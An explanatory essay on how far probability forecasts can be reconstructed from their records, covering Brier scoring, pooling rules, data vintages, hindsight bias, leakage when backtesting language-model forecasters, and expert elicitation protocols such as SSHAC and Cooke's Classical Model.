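# How far a forecast can be reconstructed from its recorded inputs and reasoning

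## What it means to reconstruct a forecast

A probability forecast is the chance of a future event, given as a number between 0 and 100%, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a volcano erupts this year. Meteorologists, intelligence analysts, expert panels and, more recently, language models produce these forecasts, and other people act on them. Reconstructing a forecast means working out how the forecaster arrived at the number, using whatever record they left. The person doing this is usually an outsider, such as an auditor, a client or a later researcher, who has only that record. It contains some of the inputs, some written reasons and, in time, the outcome. It may also contain the individual judgements behind a combined figure, the rule that combined them, or both. People mean quite different things by reconstruction, and a record that is good enough for one kind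 can be useless for another.

### Scoring a probability

A single outcome can refute a forecast of 0 or 100% and nothing in between. Rain after a 30% forecast is no scandal. Judging probabilities therefore takes many of them, and the usual yardstick is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. For n forecasts, each of which divides its probability among a set of mutually exclusive categories, the score is

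P = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ)²

where fᵢⱼ is the probability that forecast i gives to category j, and Eᵢⱼ is 1 if that category occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 2 is the score for complete certainty in something that failed to happen. Take a forecast of 70% rain and 30% no rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Many later users keep only the term for the event itself, which gives 0.09 and a scale that ends at 1, so a bare "Brier score" in a log is ambiguous by a factor of two.

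In Brier's example, a forecaster made ten rain forecasts and scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so this forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones. Forecasters also expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects to score 0.42 by saying so and 0.60 by saying that rain is certain.

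Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, it happens about 70% of the time. Brier also checked calibration in a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only half the time when the forecast was 80% or more.

Calibration is of limited use to an outsider who wants to know where a forecast came from. Good calibration shows that some body of information would justify the numbers, but not which one, or whether the forecaster had it. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states that a prediction is calibrated if and only if it is the correct conditional probability given *some* information set. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 30% of days, and says 30% every day, is calibrated. So is a colleague who studies pressure charts and says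 10% on some days and 80% on others, if it rains on 10% of the first group of days and 80% of the second.

### Three things that go into a forecast

We can write the forecast as p = w(I, ε), where I is the information set, w is the forecaster's way of weighing it, and ε is chance variation.

The information set is everything the forecaster could draw on at the time. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) includes data, expertise, theories and assumptions in it, so it is much broader than a list of sources. The weighing is how the forecaster turns this information into a probability, including any consistent lean towards yes or no. Chance variation is whatever would have differed if the forecaster had made the forecast on another occasion with the same information. In a language model, much of it comes from the random choice of each next word.

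Records preserve some of these components better than others. Most contain the number, the date and eventually the outcome, along with some of I, such as a few links, a dataset or a quoted report. If the forecaster is a statistical model, its code may preserve w in full. For a human forecaster, an outsider can expect at best a rationale, meaning the forecaster's written reasons, which may or may not describe w accurately. A single answer to one question does not reveal ε.

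Gaps in the information set can matter even when every number has survived. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice, and two forecasters estimate the probability of two heads. Each has seen one toss land heads, so each says 50%. The right combined forecast is 50% if they watched the same toss and 100% if they watched different tosses, since both then landed heads, but the log looks the same either way. Gneiting and Ranjan write that forecasts should ideally be combined by merging the information sets, but that experts usually provide probabilities, which carry less information. They quote a 1995 paper by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera on the obstacles to merging, which include the sheer extent of the data, company confidentiality and "the inability of the experts to identify clearly the empirical basis" of their intuitions. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* concludes that, for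 aggregation, information the forecasters did not use or chose to conceal can be treated as if it did not exist. That is reasonable for someone who only wants a better combined number, but an auditor may be looking for the very information that was concealed.

The same coin shows how hard it is to tell information from accident. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a forecaster who learns the first toss and so says 0% or 50%, each half the time. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss, mistakes it for the real one, and gives the same two forecasts equally often. Both average 25%, the true base rate, and their forecasts have the same spread. A single forecast of 50% could have come from either of them. The difference appears only over many rounds, because the informed forecaster's numbers vary with the outcomes (a covariance of 0.0625)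 and the misled forecaster's do not.

Satopää and colleagues built a statistical model that uses many events to split the forecasts of two groups into bias, information and noise. They call separating noise from bias for a single event "difficult, arguably impossible". Even with many events, the model has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about both and corrected for them perfectly would produce the same distribution of forecasts as unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information, and no number of scores could tell them apart. Their "noise" is also broader than ε, since it covers any variation unrelated to the outcome. The forecaster who trusted the wrong toss counts as noisy in their sense, but would give exactly the same answer if shown the same wrong toss again.

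*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies this split to language models trained with different scoring rules as the reward, pooling five runs for each rule. The version rewarded with the Brier score had the largest estimated gain in information and gained little from reduced noise. Noise reduction mattered more for the version rewarded with a logarithmic score. These estimates come from a fitted model, and their total differs slightly from the observed improvement. Still, they make it hard to treat a better score as evidence of any particular change in how a forecaster works.

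### Four kinds of check

An outsider with a record in hand can try four things, each more demanding than the last.

1. *Rescoring* compares the saved forecasts with the outcomes again. It needs the probabilities, the outcomes and the scoring formula, and no knowledge of how anyone arrived at the numbers.
2. *Recomputation* derives the published number again from its recorded components by the stated rule. It covers the arithmetic that came after the judgements, and takes the judgements as given.
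3. A *rerun* gives the same person or system the same inputs again and compares the new forecast with the old. It reaches the judgements themselves, but treats the forecaster as a sealed box.
4. A *counterfactual test* changes one input to see whether the forecast moves as the stated reasons imply. Of the four, only this one puts the reasons at risk.

A forecast can pass any of these and fail the next. In an invented example, Iris, Tom and Ruth forecast whether a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting. Iris says 60%, Tom 70% and Ruth 90%. Their employer publishes a combined forecast of 76%, and the bank cuts the rate.

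Rescoring the published forecast is quick. On Brier's original scale, its score is 2 × (0.76 − 1)², or about 0.115. The check succeeds if the employer reported that figure.

The outsider then tries to get from the three judgements to 76%, but the log omits the rule for pooling them. One of several reasonable rules uses odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so 60% becomes 1.5.

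| Rule | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the middle value | 70% |
| Mean | (60 + 70 + 90) / 3 | 73.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | odds 1.5, 2.33 and 9; the cube root of their product is 3.16; 3.16 / 4.16 | about 76% |

The last row matches, but a weighted average that gives Iris a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each also comes to 76%. An outsider therefore can't tell from the one published number which rule was used, and the two rules give different results for other inputs. If Iris had said 1% and the others 10%, the geometric mean of odds would give about 4.8% and the weighted average 8.2%. The outsider can't assume a standard practice either. Gneiting and Ranjan describe the linear pool, a weighted average of the forecasts, as the prevalent method, but many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds because it responds more to extreme judgements. *Average probabilities,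 not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities instead. So an outsider may be able to rescore a forecast perfectly but not recompute it, because the log lacks a line stating how the individual forecasts were combined. Formal protocols for expert panels can supply that line by fixing the rule in advance.

Suppose the employer does supply the rule, and it was the geometric mean of odds. Recomputation now matches the recorded forecast to the decimal. Suppose also that the outsider had given the three forecasters the same folder of material again a week after their first answers, before the meeting and any fresh news, and that they had said 65%, 70% and 80%. The same rule turns these into 72%. The result changed because Iris and Ruth gave different answers the second time, not because anyone falsified anything or made an arithmetic error. A four-point difference on one rerun is little evidence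 of whether the original 76% was a good forecast, but it does show that the second digit was partly luck.

Ruth's log gives the low latest inflation figure as the reason for her 90%. Suppose she actually settled on 90% after lunch with a confident colleague, and thought of the inflation figure only later, when the form asked for a reason. Recomputation would not reveal this, because an input of 90 produces 76 whatever reason she wrote. A rerun might not reveal it either, since she could give the same number and the same reason again. A folder with a high inflation figure and everything else unchanged would reveal it, because she would stay at 90% even though her stated reason implies that she should go lower.

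A rationale that correctly reports what drove the forecast is usually called *faithful*. Ruth's is not, and both people and language models can give unfaithful rationales. However, the test can't always distinguish an invented rationale from an incomplete one. If Ruth had relied on both the inflation figure and another fact, and either was enough for 90%, she would still have said 90% after the inflation figure changed. The outsider could distinguish the two cases by changing both inputs, but only if they knew about the other fact.

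### Why outsiders want it, and why some doubt its value

The most obvious reason to reconstruct a forecast is to find mistakes. *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research* (Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to reproduce the results of a prize-winning 2003 paper by Miller and Williams on adjusting forecasts for seasonal patterns. Two teams worked on the same 55 monthly data series. The 2003 paper didn't specify how to start the smoothing procedure, how to calculate a measure of skewness, or whether to update the forecasts as new data came in. After several rounds of clarification, the two teams' results agreed closely. Of 60 error figures, 23 still differed slightly because one team used MATLAB and the other Excel, which produced different parameter estimates. With the same parameters, the results were identical. Neither team matched the published numbers. One of the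 2003 paper's two methods still outperformed the standard technique across the full set of series, but the other did worse than the standard technique at longer horizons, contrary to what Miller and Williams had reported.

In this case the data were public, the forecaster was a formula, and the original authors answered questions. Such attempts are uncommon. In *Replications of forecasting research*, Evanschitzky and Armstrong found that replications made up 8.4% of the empirical papers in the two leading forecasting journals between 1996 and 2008, and that 35.3% of those replications fully supported the original finding.

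Another reason to reconstruct a forecast is to assign responsibility. If a bank loses money on the 76% forecast above, it will want to know whose judgement led to that number. Anyone who has the components and the rule can recompute the forecast without Ruth. Iris and Tom alone give about 65%, so including Ruth raised the forecast by about eleven points. Without the components and the rule, the bank can only blame the whole panel or no one.

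One objection to reconstructing forecasts is that a client may not need to know how a forecaster arrives at the numbers if the forecaster has a good Brier score over hundreds of resolved forecasts. Some experts cannot identify the basis of their opinions, as Dawid and his co-authors observed, but they will still give reasons if required to. Marking forecasters on their explanations could therefore favour the articulate over the accurate. The objection seems right for forecasts of tomorrow's rain, because the questions are frequent and alike, the answers arrive within a day, and a long series of scores is better evidence than any rationale.

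The argument weakens as the questions become rarer or less like the old ones. An average score on past questions applies to a new one only if the forecaster's information and way of weighing it still suit the new question, and checking this requires some reconstruction. A forecast about 2060 can't be scored yet, but it can already be recomputed, rerun and put through counterfactual tests. These can catch a wrong sum, an unstable judgement or a made-up reason, but a panel's forecast could pass all three and still be badly wrong.

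## Restoring the information the forecaster had

To rerun a forecast, an outsider needs the inputs as they were on the day it was made, and many of them will have changed since. Statistical offices revise their figures, publishers edit web pages, and forecasters find out what happened, which affects their memory of what they knew. A language model may also have learned the outcome during its training.

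### Data vintages

Suppose an economist uses the formula p = 30 − 40g to forecast whether the economy will shrink next quarter, where p is the probability that it will and g is the latest quarterly growth rate, both in per cent. In May the statistical office publishes growth of 0.1%, so the economist records a forecast of 26%. Over the following year the office receives fuller tax and survey returns and revises growth up to 0.5%. An outsider who downloads the series today and applies the same formula gets 10%.

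The outsider might conclude that the economist had added 16 points of judgement without saying so, even though nobody made a mistake. If the economy did shrink, the recorded forecast scores about 1.10 on Brier's original scale and the reconstructed one 1.62, so today's data would also make the economist look worse than they were. Strictly speaking, this is not a rerun, because the input was different. For a rerun, the outsider needs the May *data vintage*, the dataset as it stood on that date, before later revisions.

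The outcome can also depend on the vintage of the data. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ask, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The statistical office's release of 13 August settles the answer, and later revisions can't change it because the question specifies first estimates for both quarters. The second quarter had already ended by 1 July, but the question was still fair because an information set includes only what has been published by the forecast date, and the growth figure had not been.

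A reconstruction can easily include data that the forecaster didn't have. The US government publishes a month's consumer price index about ten days after the month ends, but databases file it under the month itself, so a test that reads April's inflation on 30 April uses a number that hadn't been published. Guan and Chen (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting*, avoided this by lagging the published series one month and filling the gap with an archived daily estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Their system ranked seven styles of US share portfolio each month. Adding the archived estimate raised the median correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.009 to 0.154, the largest change from any one component, though with only 36 months of data they couldn't rule out an average correlation of zero. A one-month lag corrects for late publication but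 not for revisions, which require the data as they stood at the time of the forecast.

Archives hold earlier versions of the main economic series. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes the collection at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which has quarterly snapshots of US data going back to 1965. The St. Louis Fed runs ALFRED, where users can request a series as it looked on a chosen date. Epidemiological data are also revised, because hospitals and laboratories report late, and last week's case count can keep changing for weeks. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University therefore stores dated versions of influenza and Covid-19 series. With an archive like these, a reader can find the economist's 0.1% in a few minutes.

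In other cases, the original numbers may be gone. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many data providers no longer carry the figures that investors saw at the time. Someone checking a forecast made in 2000 of Enron's profits could easily use the restated earnings, which the forecaster could not have seen.

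Even a perfect data archive contains only what was public and gives little evidence of what a particular forecaster had read. It leaves out a phone call with an official, a draft that a colleague passed around, the interest rate assumptions that a central bank's staff fed into their model, and what a forecaster learned from watching a committee for twenty years. In the earlier example, Ruth settled on 90% after lunch with a confident colleague, and no dataset records that lunch.

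### Asking the forecaster afterwards

The outsider could simply ask Ruth what she knew. The trouble is that by then she knows whether the bank cut its rate.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this effect, now called hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people short accounts of little-known events, such as the fighting in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four ways each might have ended. He told some readers that one of the endings had happened, varying which one, so some of them were told a false ending. They tended to give the reported ending a higher probability than readers who were told no ending. People still gave the reported ending a higher probability when he then asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other people who didn't know it would.

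Fischhoff and Beyth tested memory more directly in *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, also from 1975. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes. Later they asked the same students to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

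Ruth could be sincere and still mislead the outsider, because after a rate cut she might remember the signs that pointed to one and forget the rest. A rough note dated before the meeting is better evidence of the information she had than a careful interview afterward.

People who judge other people's forecasts are also prone to hindsight. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, had human experts look for reasoning errors in a language model's forecasts. Selecting only the worst-scoring forecasts would have invited hindsight, since some of those events were just surprising. The researchers therefore also selected forecasts that did much worse than those of a more accurate system, which had forecast the same questions from the same stored web pages without knowing the outcomes. The experts found significant errors of strategic reasoning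 in the forecasts for 24 of the 130 questions selected in these two ways.

### Models that have already seen the answer

Testing a language model on open questions means waiting months for results, so researchers often use questions that have already resolved. In this practice, called backtesting or pastcasting, they try to restrict the model to information that was available on some earlier date. Any later information that reaches the model is called *leakage*.

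Some of the information a model had when it made a forecast is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, but Paleka and colleagues regard this date as a guideline. One version of GPT-4o, officially trained on data up to October 2023, couldn't give a date for that year's meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly named 15 November, a date officials had announced only on 8 November. They couldn't be sure the model had learned the date from data after its official cutoff, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October and the model might have guessed.

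A simple remedy would be to tell the model to ignore any information from after the forecast date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether this works. The researchers gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, three times per model in each condition. They instructed the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest knowledge cutoff among the models, so every model could have been trained on the answers. The other 276 or so had resolved after the latest cutoff, so none could have been. If a model could follow the instruction, its Brier scores on the two groups should have been about the same.

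The instruction closed 48% of the gap in scores between the old and new questions. The remaining 52% is a share of that gap, so it doesn't mean that 52% of the forecasts were contaminated. On the one-term Brier scale, the remaining gap was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three that their developers had trained specifically to reason. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either group (0.067 and 0.097). The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

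Question difficulty seems to explain little of the models' gap between the old and new questions, because human forecasters on Metaculus scored about the same on both. Their predictions from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 on the old group and 0.243 on the new one, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The models' gap of 0.13 seems to come from models without the instruction, since 52% of it is about 0.07, in line with the gaps reported with the instruction.

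The human figures leave one doubt, however, because even a model that obeyed the instruction perfectly might do worse on the new questions. It would be looking at most about 15 months ahead on the old questions and at least two years ahead on the new ones. A second comparison in the study avoids this problem by testing two models on the same questions. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek may have memorised the outcomes or just learned more of that autumn's news, but either way it was using text that the instruction had ruled out.

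An outsider couldn't have caught this by reading the models' reasoning traces. When the models were asked to reason under the instruction, their traces were over 98% free of explicit references to later events.

### Search results from the future

Most forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers have commonly relied on an ordinary search engine's date filter to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they limited Google searches to pages from before the question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. They did the same on DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then graded each page from 0 to 4 for later information.

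| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hinted at the answer or gave it | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer outright | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The researchers measured how leaked answers affect a forecaster's score, using 93 questions from 2025 that each had at least one Google result giving the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 with no search results and 0.242 with only the clean ones. With the strongly leaking pages, which averaged fewer than five per question, its score improved to 0.108. A reader who saw only that last score would mistake it for forecasting skill. The same model graded the pages for leakage and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times, and its grades exactly matched human ones in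 only 76% of cases. The gap in scores seems too large for these problems to explain.

Many of the leaks came from pages edited after their stated date. A database of missile tests, first published in 2017, came up in a search limited to dates before November 2021, although its owners had kept adding launches until 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the printed date would not have helped. Sometimes the article was unchanged, but a box of related headlines beside it revealed the answer. Leaks were more common with older cutoffs, presumably because publishers had had longer to change the pages. About 46% of pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions.

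Even if all the pages with later information are removed, the selection and order of the remaining search results can still hint at what happened next, because search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge of what turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

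The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. If a researcher in 2025 tests a model using only resolved questions, and includes one about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have come before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in a way that gave the answer away. Search filters can't prevent this, so the researcher has to leave out every question for which one of the possible answers could not yet have come true.

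### OracleProto

*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these precautions in a four-step procedure that still lets models search the live web.

1. *Admission.* Each question has a resolution date τ and a forecast cutoff χ, and each model M has a knowledge cutoff κ_M. The model may answer the question only if κ_M ≤ χ < τ. The forecast cutoff is always one day before resolution. A question that resolved on 16 April 2026 thus has a cutoff of 15 April, and a model trained on data up to May can't take it.
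2. *Date-limited search.* The model writes the search terms and nothing else. The test software adds the end date, so the model can't alter it. Each attempt allows up to four searches with five results each.
3. *Content filter.* A second model reads every result and drops it if the text mentions anything later than the cutoff, including scheduled events and speculation, or if there is doubt. This model never sees the question or the answer.
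4. *Audit.* After the experiment, the researchers check a sample of the results that got past the filter.

A filter that knows the outcome can remove information that was available at the time. Wang and colleagues describe a different system, Agentic Time Machine, with such a filter. The filter removed a forecast of award nominations, apparently because the forecast was right, even though it had been published two days before the announcement and a person forecasting at the time could have read it.

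Ma and colleagues tested 15 models at various reasoning settings, for a total of 27 configurations. Each configuration attempted 300 questions three times, giving 24,300 trials. For the audit, they randomly sampled 10,000 search results that had passed the filter, and a language model flagged 137 as stating a fact dated after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the unflagged results. The paper therefore reports residual leakage of 1.37%.

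The 1.37% is a share of search results, not of questions or forecasts. The share of forecasts affected could well be higher, because a model reads several results before it answers. For GLM-5, one of the models, about 7.6 results per trial remained after filtering. If the leaks were spread at random, roughly one trial in ten would contain at least one, though many of the leaks would be unrelated to the question. The total share of results that are leaks could also be as high as around 1.7%, because finding none in 1,000 unflagged results is compatible with up to about 0.3% of them being leaks.

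Some leaks are not covered by the definition. One question asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its resolution date was 8 June, so the cutoff was 7 June, and the rules allowed a race report dated 7 June that named all three. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and gave the right answer in all three attempts. Another configuration of the same model didn't search, guessed from the general strength of the teams, and got no credit. The difference between their scores reflects searching rather than forecasting ability.

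The researchers also tested the effect of the content filter by giving four models the same questions with no search, with date-limited search alone, and with the filter added. On a scale from 0 to 100, GLM-5 scored 45, 72 and 56 respectively. Across the four models, removing the filter added between 12.7 and 16.4 points, more than the 11 points that separated the best and worst of the 27 configurations in the main test. Two research groups with different filters could therefore easily rank the same models differently. Some of the gain comes from legitimate information rather than leakage, because the filter keeps only 40 to 43% of results and also removes legitimate ones. It removes announcements of scheduled meetings, which any human forecaster would have seen, and in one case it removed a page from September 2025 that it had wrongly classified as later than April 2026.

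Every forecast is dated just before its question resolved, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models forecast months ahead. The models choose from a list of answers without giving probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score from the results. The researchers saved queries and search results, so an outsider can often read what a model read, but anyone who repeats the searches today may get different pages.

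### Frozen copies of the web

The alternative is to copy the relevant part of the web in advance and let models search only the copy. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bench to the Future* for several hundred questions, storing tens of thousands of pages for each. They report results comparable to those of models that used the live internet on questions still open. Liptay and colleagues, from the same company, FutureSearch, put the number of questions at 299 and say the pages were saved when each question was written, so the model can't see later edits. Their successor to the benchmark has 1,417 questions and about 10,100 pages per question.

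An outsider can repeat such a test years later using the same stored pages, but the model may not see the same ones. FutureSearch describes its search tool, RetroSearch, as sending each query to a live search engine, discarding every result that is not in the stored collection or other archives, and writing new summaries from the stored text. The live engine's current results therefore determine which stored pages the model sees and in what order. Wang and colleagues point out that the same query can return different results on different days, and that pages made prominent by later events can rise to the top. Their archive ranks documents using only word statistics from before the forecast date, so the same query returns the same results.

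Limited coverage is the bigger drawback, because a model can't find a page that nobody saved. *FutureSim* (2026) gives its models 7.36 million news articles, but they come from only 141 sources and are unlikely to include a local court notice or an obscure ministry's spreadsheet. Missing pages are also hard to detect from the scores. Liptay and colleagues ran one model eight times on each of 200 especially difficult questions, and on 89 of them, none of the eight forecasts was on the right side of 50%. They could not say whether the stored pages lacked the crucial fact, the question was too hard, or the outcome was unlikely.

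Wang and colleagues try to get some of the advantages of both an archive and the live web by drawing half of the candidates for each search from each source and filtering the live half. The filter withheld 16% of about 300,000 web pages. When they rechecked 3,087 pages with the reviewing model set to more careful reasoning, it flagged 14 of the pages it had previously let through as disclosing later information.

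Freezing the pages doesn't stop newer models from learning the outcomes in training, so a frozen set goes out of date as new models arrive. Most leading models have now trained on data from after the 2025 questions. FutureSearch's newest set has 2,386 questions, asked as of late April and May 2026, and one model on its leaderboard, Claude Opus 5, has a knowledge cutoff in May 2026. To check for leakage, FutureSearch asked the model about five hard-to-guess events from that May, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. The model's lead was also no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff, where memorised outcomes should have helped most. FutureSearch has a stake in this finding, since its own first-placed entry uses forecasts from Opus 5, but it concedes that the model has better knowledge of spring 2026 news than its rivals and may search more precisely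 as a result.

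## What expert panels record, and recomputing their combined forecast

The employer of Iris, Tom and Ruth published a combined forecast without the rule that produced it. Organisations that depend on expert panels for decisions about nuclear plants, volcanoes or food safety try to prevent this by following a written protocol for *elicitation*. Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from experts. The protocol sets out how to choose the experts, what to ask them, how to combine their answers into one forecast and what records to keep.

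These panels mostly forecast quantities rather than yes-or-no events, usually as percentiles. If an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for next year's inflation are 1%, 2.5% and 5%, the expert sees a 5% chance that inflation will be below 1%, a 50% chance that it will be below 2.5%, and a 5% chance that it will be above 5%.

### From briefing to report

Some of the most detailed documentation rules come from the study of earthquakes. In the 1980s, two large studies used expert judgement to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose initials became the name of the procedure it designed. The rules described here are from the NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines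 for SSHAC Hazard Studies*.

A SSHAC study produces a logic tree. Each node is something uncertain, such as the largest earthquake a fault can produce, and each branch is one possible value or model, with a weight. The weights at a node add up to one. Analysts calculate the hazard for every combination of branches and weight each result by the product of the weights along its path. An outsider therefore needs every branch and weight to recompute the hazard.

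The experts on these panels record the information they had more fully than most forecasters do. NRC asks them to list all the data they considered, including data they didn't use, and to state how much they relied on each item. They also compile a bibliography, partly to document which literature they knew at the time.

At the two higher levels of study, the experts then attend at least three workshops, where they hear from people who hold relevant data, listen to advocates of rival models argue with each other, and present a preliminary model of their own for criticism. A review panel comments in writing after each workshop, the leaders of the study reply in writing, and both documents go into the project record. The experts build their model between workshops, in closed working meetings that usually last three to five days, with perhaps one or two reviewers watching.

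NRC also recommends that the experts not document their preliminary models in detail in the project report, because people who have put a lot of work into writing up an early view may be reluctant to change it. This is sensible advice for getting a good forecast, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the experts thought before the criticism or what changed their minds.

When the model is final, the experts put its branches, weights and data files into a hazard input document for the analyst who runs the calculation. An outsider needs this document to recompute the result, and NRC mentions third-party spot checks as one of its advantages. The document "does not provide any discussion or justification for the values". The experts put that in the final report, where they must give the technical basis for each weight and for leaving out any model. NRC says a study's acceptability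 "ultimately depends on the transparency and traceability of its documentation".

SSHAC studies come in four levels of increasing cost. At Levels 1 to 3, a named team builds a single model that every member has to endorse, so the report doesn't show who wanted which weight. At Level 4, each expert builds a separate model and writes a report on it, which goes into an appendix. A facilitator then combines the models, generally with equal weights. Level 4 gives an outsider the most information to work with, but sometimes there are too many combinations to run. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear sites, had 10²⁶ combinations of branches, which would take a computer running a billion per second about three billion years. Analysts on some projects have removed minor branches or merged similar ones to save time, but the NRC discourages this because the experts may no longer recognise the model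 as theirs.

Other protocols are lighter. In SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), experts write down their judgements privately, discuss them, and then agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion. The organisers record the participants' expertise and interests, the evidence, the private judgements and the agreed result on standard forms. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, see one another's answers under code names, discuss them and answer privately again. An analyst then averages the second set of answers.

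The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) issued guidance in 2014 that covers a Sheffield-style workshop, a survey in several rounds, and the Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance on test questions. An EFSA panel's records depend on which method it chooses. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) says that users of the Classical Model prepare a project description, a briefing document that explains the questions and the scoring, and sometimes a consent form in which experts disclose conflicts of interest. EFSA recommends combining the project description and the briefing document. Hanea and Nane also want "all questions to be made available" after a study. Many recent studies have done this, but some older ones did not.

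| Protocol | Record of individual judgements | What turns them into one forecast | Are names tied to answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSHAC, Levels 1–3 | Little, because the team builds one model | Agreement within the team | No, the whole team endorses the model |
| SSHAC, Level 4 | A full model and report from each expert | A formula, generally equal weights | Yes |
| SHELF | Private judgements from before the discussion | Agreement in the workshop | Within the workshop |
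| IDEA | Private answers from before and after the discussion | A formula, often equal weights | By code name |
| Classical Model | Every percentile for every question | A formula, with weights from test questions | Usually only in the client's copy |

### Formula or discussion

Anyone who has the experts' answers and the formula for combining them can recompute the panel's forecast exactly. When experts agree on a forecast through discussion, there is no such formula. Suppose Iris, Tom and Ruth had met to discuss the interest rate and, starting from 60%, 70% and 90%, had agreed on 80%. A SHELF record would contain all four numbers, but the experts would have got from the first three to the fourth by talking. Ruth may have pointed out a fact that the others had missed, or she may just have been the most senior person in the room. Good minutes might show which, but nobody could derive 80%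 from them. The three couldn't simply repeat the meeting either, because they have already heard each other's arguments.

IDEA falls in between. An outsider can recompute the final average from the second set of answers and see how much each expert's answers changed after the discussion, but not why.

Discussion among experts may produce a better forecast, even if nobody can replay the discussion. NRC contrasts SSHAC with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts arrive able to answer the questions and that the analyst only has to extract the answers. NRC argues that in earthquake studies, existing models are rarely good enough for experts just to choose among them and assign weights, so the experts have to learn from each other and build something new. Defending a model to critics can expose an unstated assumption or a range too narrow for the evidence. Trial calculations also show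 which disagreements affect the result, so the experts can concentrate on those.

Talking would also help the two forecasters who each saw a coin land heads. They could find out in a minute whether they had seen the same toss, which no one can calculate from their probabilities.

Hanea and Nane mention that discussion has its own dangers, including group biases, halo effects and dominating personalities. NRC relies on the review panel to notice when a discussion goes wrong. The panel's letters are useful evidence that the experts followed the procedure and considered the main alternatives, but nobody can use them to check whether a weight of 0.6 should have been 0.4.

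### Cooke's Classical Model

The Classical Model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed in the late 1980s, is the best-known method for weighting experts by performance. Each expert answers the client's questions and also some test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them. The model's main assumption is that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the client's questions.

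The best test questions are about figures that will soon be published. Hanea and Nane give the example of asking experts in November 2019 about childhood vaccination rates in a report due in December. Questions about the past are easier to find, but an expert working alone could look up the answers, which is a human form of leakage. Hanea and Nane therefore want a facilitator with the expert for these questions, at least by video.

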